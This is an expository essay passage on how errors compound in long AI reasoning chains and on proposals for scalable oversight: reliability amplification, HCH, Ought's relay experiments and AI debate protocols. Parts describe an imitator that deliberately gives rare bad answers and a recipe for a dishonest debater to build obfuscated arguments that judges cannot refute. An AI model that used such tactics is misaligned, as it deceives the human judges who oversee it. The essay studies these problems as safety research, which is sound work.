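The most direct evidence about imitation comes from a comparison of two base models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

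Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (abandoned an approach that wasn't working) much more often than Llama did. To test whether these behaviors caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on examples of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reinforcement learning, this version of Llama did about as well as Qwen. A version trained instead on meaningless filler of the same length stayed at 30% to 35%.

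Surprisingly, examples with wrong final answers worked as well as those with correct ones. The examples only had to look like careful work at first, because reinforcement could then strengthen the checks that led to right answers. Without reinforcement, a model trained on such examples might keep writing checks that don't catch errors.

Gandhi and colleagues also examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found little checking or backtracking. This fits the theoretical worry that people leave their corrections out of what they publish. They selected documents that did contain these habits and had another model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, followed by reinforcement learning. Training on a control set with few of the habits, rewritten in the same way, brought little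 improvement.

Imitation can therefore teach a model basic self-correction, which reinforcement can strengthen. How much a model learns from imitation alone seems to depend on the text it imitates. Greater size may not make up for missing examples, since even Llama-3.1-70B, with over twenty times as many parameters, rarely backtracked. However, the training comparison covers only two small models and one game, and other habits may matter more in other kinds of tasks.

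### Training on mistakes and their corrections

If ordinary text contains too few corrections, developers can add more. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in the data that developers use for further training. The median answer contained none in five widely used collections of ordinary answers, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of the collections written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematical problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on 600,000 samples of reasoning, had blind spots between −5% and 11% on the three tests. A negative blind spot means the model was slightly better at correcting its own errors than a user's.

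Both models learned to correct themselves by imitation, without reinforcement learning during this stage. But the examples they imitated came from models trained with reinforcement learning, and human text contains far fewer corrections.

In Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) included corrections in a model's training data from the start. They generated artificial grade-school problems and inserted wrong steps into the solutions, correcting each one immediately. Models trained on this text solved more new problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text.

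Researchers inserted errors into language models' training data at rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. In some versions, they excluded the wrong steps from what the model learned to write. With one type of inserted error, the models calculated 0.05 or fewer unnecessary quantities per problem in most tests, even at the 50% rate. Excluding the wrong steps made little difference.

The companion paper, Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), reports that many of the models' mistakes were systematic. A model would treat a quantity as ready to calculate before it had everything the calculation needed. The researchers could detect some of these mistakes in the model's internal activity before it wrote the first step. The same model may repeat the mistake if given the problem again, so several attempts would not be independent checks.

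Developers can also train models directly to correct their mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training seven open models to prefer text that flags and fixes a wrong step over text that builds on it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained the most on a standard mathematics test, rising from 55.7% to 59.1%. About 1.4 of those 3.4 percentage points came from an earlier stage of training that did not teach correction. Qwen3-8B improved only from 72.9% to 73.7%, perhaps because it already corrected itself fairly often.

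The same paper cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that training a model to copy recorded corrections can fail because the recorded errors differ from the model's own. DAgger addresses this problem in imitation learning. Tsui's models did well after copying corrections, but Tsui tested them on planted errors, so they may do less well on their own errors.

### How many steps models can complete

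Reasoning models can now complete some fairly long chains. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the numbers for many words in a single answer, and looked for the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. The last two columns of the table assume a constant error rate.

| Model | Longest list | Residual error rate | Chance of 5,000 error-free steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 | 60% |
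| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 | 0.009% |

The researchers checked only the final total, so these rates exclude any errors the model corrected in its working. Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words.

Models make errors much sooner when they have more to keep track of. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested 12 models on puzzles that require rearranging items into a target order using allowed moves. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Had its error rate per move stayed constant, it would have solved 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50.

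Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate grows along the chain, by a fitted 0.1 percentage points or so per step. Starting from 78% accuracy at ten moves, this gives 35% at 30 and 11% at 50, close to the observed results. They think the error rate grows because the model has more trouble tracking the current arrangement as the text gets longer. But puzzles that need more moves are also harder to plan, which could explain some of the decline. Letting models use programs to carry out the moves raised accuracy from 17–42% to 76–94%.

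Current models still make many errors in long practical calculations. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, had several models complete American tax returns, in which one cell often depends on others:

| Model | Cells correct | Whole returns correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 83.2% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 6% |

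With independent errors, GPT-6 would get 38% of returns right only if each return had about five cells. Real returns have many more, so the errors must cluster. Some returns are probably much harder than others, and one wrong cell can make the cells that depend on it wrong too.

The models did much better when they wrote a program to calculate the returns and revised it after seeing where its results differed from known correct returns. On a separate set of returns, revision raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 52.5% to 95% and GPT-6's from 95% to 100%. Qwen 3.6 8B, a much smaller model, stayed at zero. This was not self-correction in the strict sense, because the models relied on the known returns to detect their errors. The results suggest that most of the models could repair errors once they had this information.

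### A million steps without an error

Models can complete far longer chains if someone divides the work for them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A model working alone would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake.

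Their system, called MAKER, has three parts:

1. Each call to a model handles a single move.
2. The system keeps asking for answers until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes.
3. It discards answers with signs of trouble before counting the votes.

Suppose a model gives the right move with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same. If the votes are independent, the right move wins with probability

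p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99%, each vote added to the required lead multiplies the odds of a correct move by 99. A three-vote lead would leave an average of about one error in the whole task and a 34% chance of none. A four-vote lead would raise that chance to about 99%, and each move would take only about four votes on average. The required lead therefore grows very slowly with the length of the task.

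The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Anyone can divide it into single moves in advance, and a simple rule determines each move. A model can work out the next move from the current position alone, without remembering or understanding the earlier ones. Each step also has one right answer in a standard form, so a program can count the votes. In a proof, by contrast, choosing the steps is a large part of the work, and two correct next steps may look different.

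Voting also fails on any step that a model gets wrong more often than right, and one such step in a million would ruin the result. Meyerson and colleagues succeeded, so no step in this task was that difficult for their system, but a mathematical argument may well contain a step that is.

Handling each step separately also has a drawback. *LEAD* (2026) compares several ways of solving the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about jumping checkers, including one in which the model is given only the current position. This prevents the effect found in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where earlier errors made later ones more likely, but the model also can't use the history to detect that the position is wrong.

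Instead of voting, a system can check each step and retry until something passes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, work out how good the check must be. Let α be the highest chance that an accepted step is wrong when everything before it is right. To guarantee that all N steps are right with probability at least 1 − δ, the system needs

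α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

In the worst case, where later steps never repair an error, a 90% chance of a correct result after 5,000 steps requires that at most one accepted step in about 47,000 be wrong. Over a million steps, the limit is about one in ten million. The same limits apply to a person's error rate without any checking. Extra retries make it more likely that some answer passes the check, but don't make the accepted answers more reliable.

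Liu and colleagues' experiments illustrate how much work is lost by starting over, although they do not test this guarantee. They gave pairs of unrelated mathematics problems to eight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3-Thinking and GPT-OSS families. On average, the models solved both problems in a single attempt 8.2% of the time. With up to 128 attempts, they solved both in the same attempt for only 33.3% of the pairs. Combining correct answers from different attempts would have solved more pairs, but only with a reliable way to recognise which answers were correct.

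### Half-lives and METR's time horizons

Most of these tests use a single type of task. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses a wide range of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined in the same way.

These two numbers offer a simple test of Ord's half-life model. If a model fails at a constant rate and its 50% horizon is h, it succeeds at a task of length t with probability

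2^(−t/h)

Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32h. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model.

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimates | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Constant rate that matches the 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min |
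| Constant rate that matches the 80% horizon | 1 h 24 min | 27 min |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. With a constant rate and a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, it would have a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task, but its estimated success rate at that length was 80%. Fitting Hamilton's curve to these two horizons gives a κ of about 0.48, which is closer to the human value of 0.37 than to the value of 1 for a constant failure rate.

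Opus 4.5 might have corrected more of its errors as it went along, but there is a simpler explanation. It would have exactly the two horizons that METR estimated if it could never do 16% of the tasks, whatever their length, and failed at the others at a constant rate with a half-life of about 6 hours 26 minutes. Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within every task.

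The mismatch could also come partly from the measurements. The time a task takes a person is a rough guide to how many steps it takes a model. METR had few very long tasks, which makes the longer horizon uncertain. It also estimated both horizons by fitting a smooth curve to results from tasks of all lengths, so the shape of the curve affects their ratio.

Success on the puzzles that Guo and colleagues used followed the opposite pattern, falling faster than a constant error rate predicts. This may be because the puzzles were more alike than METR's tasks, so differences in difficulty hid less of the rise in the error rate. Neither result gives a general rule for how errors accumulate in language models.

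METR's newer figures don't settle the question either. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. Two months later, a correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. A constant rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 82 to 103 minutes, still at least three times the earlier estimate of 27 minutes, though that came from the older tasks.

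METR reports only that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be at least about five hours. A shorter 80% horizon would therefore be evidence against a constant rate, but a longer one would show little, because the 50% horizon could be much longer than 16 hours.

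## Proposals to extend human deliberation with AI, and tests of them

A program can count votes on a move in the Tower of Hanoi, but most questions worth long thought don't have answers in a standard form for it to tally. Many people, or imitations of people, working together on such a question need another way to stop one bad contribution from spoiling the result.

### Reliability amplification

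Christiano took up this problem in October 2016. He hoped to combine many weak, fast agents into a slower but more capable one, as HCH does, and saw that doing this naively would make the result less reliable. If an answer needs ten agents, each fails 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the answer, then the answer is bad about 10% of the time. Repeating this step six times, with each new agent made of ten old ones, raises a failure rate of one in a million to 63%.

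Failure here means something worse than a slip. Christiano treats each agent as good with probability 1 − ε and as an adversary with probability ε. His remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, works as follows:

1. Three agents discuss the question for a while.
2. Each proposes an action.
3. Each votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

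Two or more of the three agents are bad about 3ε² of the time, and then the vote probably fails. Exactly one is bad about 3ε of the time, which is far more common. What happens next depends on whether the two good agents can recognise the bad proposal. If s is the chance that the group adopts it anyway, the failure rate after the vote is about

3εs + 3ε²

If the good agents can't tell good proposals from bad, the group in effect picks at random, so s is one third and voting doesn't lower the failure rate. If they always can, s is zero and only the second term remains. This is Christiano's best case, in which the failure rate falls from ε to about ε². With ε at 1%, it falls to 0.03%. He expected something in between. If the good agents are fooled one time in ten, the rate falls from 1% to about 0.33%, and each further round of voting cuts it by roughly the same factor.

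Whether this is enough depends on how much the rest of the scheme increases failures. In the best case, a single vote more than makes up for a tenfold rise, provided ε starts below one in 300. If the good agents are fooled one time in ten, two rounds of voting are needed, which takes nine times as many agents. Christiano thought it "quite plausible", but not certain, that the gains in ability would outweigh these drawbacks.

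### When the vote can't help

Redundant computation ordinarily assumes that all the working copies will give the same answer, but people who reason well may give different ones. In Christiano's example, agents pick at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't reach agreement, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%.

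Long projects make agreement harder. Three mathematicians may each propose a sensible first lemma, but each lemma belongs to a different plan for the proof. Once the group picks one, it depends on the person who proposed it, and if that person fails later, the others don't know how to continue. Christiano proposes that the three work out a shared plan that any of them could continue. Working out the plan and criticising one another's proposals would leave each of them less time to think about the question itself.

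The agents also have to be roughly equal in ability. A much cleverer adversary could propose something with a flaw the other two agents can't see, or tip the choice between their proposals towards the one more likely to fail. Christiano thinks the scheme probably can't be saved if an agent is usually a friendly human but occasionally a malicious superintelligence.

A commenter pointed out another limit of the scheme, which assumes that failures occur at random regardless of the question. When most copies would get a question wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If mathematicians had voted on Kempe's proof in 1880, for example, most would have accepted it. Christiano treats such questions as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. They may be the main problem for copies of a single person, because the copies would share the same misunderstandings.

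### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018 Yudkowsky published a critique of Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky first objected that a system made of good parts need not be good. If honest people each carry out one small step of a computation that none of them understands, their honesty doesn't affect what the computation does. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

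Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy whose members each start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stop work at the end of that day. He asked how it could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. He saw no way for the members to do this unless they were blindly running some cleverer program, in which case their good intentions would no longer control the result.

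Christiano replied that his argument didn't depend on good parts adding up to a good whole. In his view, a system turns against its makers because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that the agents could go wrong by running an optimiser they didn't understand. He thought the two men's disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and he proposed settling it by experiment.

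Yudkowsky's other objections concerned imitation. He valued the idea that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but he thought such a copy would be harder to build than a system that outperforms the person. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. Whether an imperfect copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. A slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical copy would be fine, but one that merely passes for human in conversation could differ in any way that people fail to notice.

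He also estimated how much testing it would take to catch an imitator that occasionally gives bad answers on purpose. If a bureaucracy exchanges a quadrillion messages and the imitator gives a bad one a millionth of the time, a billion messages will be bad, yet comparing one of its messages with a real person's reveals almost nothing. Yudkowsky estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against a single bad imitator would take about seven million comparisons, or 14 million if it were hidden among a million candidates. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of work.

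Yudkowsky said he might have this wrong. Christiano guessed that a handful of comparisons per bad imitator would be enough, under plausible assumptions he did not state. But Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and did not rely on it. He hoped that a stronger system could inspect the inner workings of a weaker one, and that researchers could search for situations in which an agent would behave worst. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

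The exchange left the main disagreement where it was, since neither man had evidence about how far people can divide up hard thinking.

### Ten minutes each

The research organisation Ought (2018) built a web app called Relay for experiments in which people take turns working in a shared workspace. Each person has a strict time limit, such as ten minutes, but may divide up the work in any way or not at all.

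Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers used the app to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. Each player spent ten minutes on a problem, then left notes and code for a successor who had seen none of it. One person working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players started 40 problems and spent a total of 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but solved only four.

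The longest relay, with 41 players, probably failed because of a bug in one line of code. The program marked the first digit of a number as unused when it should have marked it as used. The bug was still there when the program reached the last player, because nobody could both learn what the program was for and check it for errors in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an incorrect answer, off by only one in the eighth decimal place.

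One player recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Reading them could use up the whole turn. It went better when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players began labeling their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up instead of solving problems.

These results are weak evidence about HCH. The players were new to the format, there was no control group of people working alone, and little effort went into each of the many problems. The players also passed the work from one person to the next, whereas HCH branches into a tree. But the persistent bug suggests a risk of short turns, because new people are useful for finding errors only if they have time to understand the work.

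Trees also take a lot of work to test with people, since a small question can branch into hundreds. In its experiments on dividing up questions, Ought reduced this work by letting participants called oracles, who had full background information and unlimited budgets, answer the least informative subquestions directly. This makes an experiment practical but doesn't show whether participants without that information could have answered those subquestions.

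### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another proposal, AI debate, has two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. One debater breaks the claim into parts, the other attacks a part, and they continue until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide. The judge sees only one path through an argument that may be enormous. Proponents hope that an honest debater can always steer the dispute towards the flaw in an opponent's argument.

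In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people played both roles and argued about physics problems. The researchers fixed several flaws in the procedure. For example, when debaters exploited ambiguous words, the researchers added a form of cross-examination to establish what each statement meant. They could not stop a dishonest debater from often building an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could locate the error.

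Suppose, for example, that a debater claims 8,051 is prime, arguing that it has no divisor from 2 to 50 and none from 51 to 8,050. The second claim is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, and anyone with a calculator can find this out. If the debater instead made the same kind of argument about a number of several hundred digits that is the product of two large primes, a quick test would show that the number isn't prime but wouldn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The honest debater would know that one of the two claims is false, but not which one to attack.

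Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

- A
- If A, then F

Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each in the same way. To defend A, they pick another uncertain statement B and assert "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to check 922 for a 90% chance.

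An honest argument can look much like a flawed one to the judge, who in both cases sees a long argument in which nearly every step holds up, and a debater who insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. The prime number example is probably harmless, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop trusting arguments that depend on it. But for every physics question they had studied, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build a flawed argument that a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long, and to support them a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim.

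They drew their evidence from a small group of debaters and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, something similar happened in mathematics without any dishonesty, when Simpson refuted Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem but couldn't find the flaw in their proof.

One response is to let the honest debater argue that the whole argument is suspicious. In the discussion of the report, the reply was that experts often sense this from long experience but can't justify it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the problem arises because an AI system may have a short computation that it can check, while the version a person could check is too long to write out. The debate therefore has to explore the long version a little at a time.

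The same problem affects HCH. A tree of people can split a question into subquestions that nobody in it can answer reliably, and a reader may have to inspect the whole tree to tell it from a sound one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay right unless it has many flaws.

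### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judge decides the last one. The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it is wrong.

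In the logic example, the estimator correctly treats F as false, so it gives A and "if A, then F" a 50% chance each. After ten splits, it gives each claim 1,023 chances in 1,024 of being true. If the prover always says that this is too low, it gains a tiny amount on each of the 1,023 true claims and loses a large amount on the false one, so its average gain is exactly zero. It could do better only if it could locate the flaw in its own argument. An honest prover can gain points on average, because an estimator that wrongly doubts a true conclusion has to misjudge some subclaim, and the prover can follow that misjudgment down to a claim that the judge checks. The points at stake grow each round, so a late success outweighs earlier losses.

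The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The prover must know the answers to its own subclaims if it is to win with a true claim.
- The estimator can use somewhat more computing power than the prover. The bound on its work grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten.
- The argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability x of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρx, for some modest number ρ.

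Suppose a drug works if most studies support that conclusion, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Here ρ is 4. An honest prover with only unstable arguments loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

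Their guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also depends on the judge's verdicts being correct. If people tend to find pessimistic statements improbable, for instance, a prover could phrase its claims to exploit this, and the estimator would have no good defence.

An earlier preprint of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected definition.

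### Long chains have no shortcut

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second, Bob, wins at once if he can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

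Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice is lying, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on another lie, so after d rounds he catches her with a probability of at least 1 in ρ^d. Suppose every claim rests on 99 papers, two thirds of which support it, so that ρ is 4, and the debate lasts five rounds. The bottom level then has about 9.5 billion claims, but Bob catches a lie about once in 1,024 debates. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad one would overturn it, and ρ rises to 50. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

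Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can ask people questions but can't use knowledge of how they reach their answers. For a derivation that needs all of its 5,000 steps, ρ is 5,000. To be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the derivation is sound, a checker must then ask people about at least 4,500 of the steps. Debate therefore barely reduces the number of steps people must judge in chains where errors compound fastest.

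Debate can save a lot of checking when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion and no single piece is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. This leaves out long philosophical arguments in which each step is necessary and a matter of judgment. Nobody has shown how to check such arguments with little effort, and both protocols are still only theoretical.

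### Deliberating without outsiders

Debate at least brings in a human judge from outside. In Christiano's original proposal of 2012, a simulated person thinks for as long as necessary in a sealed environment, and nobody else reviews the conclusion. Some of the safeguards that people normally rely on would still work there:

| Safeguard | One simulated person | Many copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
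| Rereading after a break | Works, but blind spots remain | A fresh copy can read without attachment to the work |
| Programs that check calculations and proofs | Work | Work |
| Colleagues with other training | Missing | Missing, unless copies study different things |
| Experiments | Only if the environment allows them | Only if the copies have access to the world |
| Other people who use the result | Missing | Copies who build on an answer may run into contradictions |

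Much of the correction in the historical cases came from the safeguards missing here, as outsiders such as Ferguson and Simpson exposed the errors. If Kapranov and Voevodsky could persuade each other to dismiss a sound objection, a thousand copies of one of them might do so more easily.

In Christiano's later version with the oracle J, the person is less isolated because they can talk to others and run experiments. But a few days of conversation can't replace decades in which other people use a result and complain when it fails.

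The loss matters most in philosophy. A simulated mathematician who doubts a lemma can check it by writing the proof in Lean, but nobody has an answer key for questions about what is worth wanting. A deliberator therefore can't measure how often they catch their own mistakes or how often they abandon a correct view. The earlier formula for repeated checking shows why this is a problem. Suppose a person repeatedly reconsiders a yes-or-no question and is twice as likely to give up a wrong view as a right one. They will eventually be wrong a third of the time, and more reflection won't lower this share. If they are equally likely to give up either, they will eventually be wrong half the time, however carefully they began.

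A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report argues that wrong beliefs come in sets, so that when one leads to a contradiction, another explains it away. Two people with different worldviews can then compare arguments step by step without agreeing on which step is invalid. Copies of one person would share a worldview, so they might agree on every step and still be wrong. The computer engineer Wei Dai is among those who have worried that people aren't safe to scale up in this way. Someone who lives sensibly enough with ordinary powers might accidentally use vastly greater ones to do harm that is terrible even by their own standards.

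Optimists reply that deliberators don't have to think like one person in an armchair. They could assign some copies to attack whatever the others conclude, give different copies different books to read, keep a record of past mistakes, and put off irreversible decisions. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time to think. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", but doubted anyone could build one from copies that last a day.

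Some evidence supports this reply. People judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else wrote them, so a copy assigned to criticise would probably find errors that the original missed. The relay players started labelling and tidying their notes without being told to, so even strangers with ten minutes each will invent practices that help the next person. None of these practices caught the bug in the 41-person relay, though a rule that every tenth player should only test the code might have.

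Deliberators could test their rules for mathematics on problems whose answers they can check, but in ethics they would have to choose the rules by the same judgment that the rules are supposed to correct. If the deliberators were imitations, they would also have to keep following those rules in situations that no recording of a real person covers.
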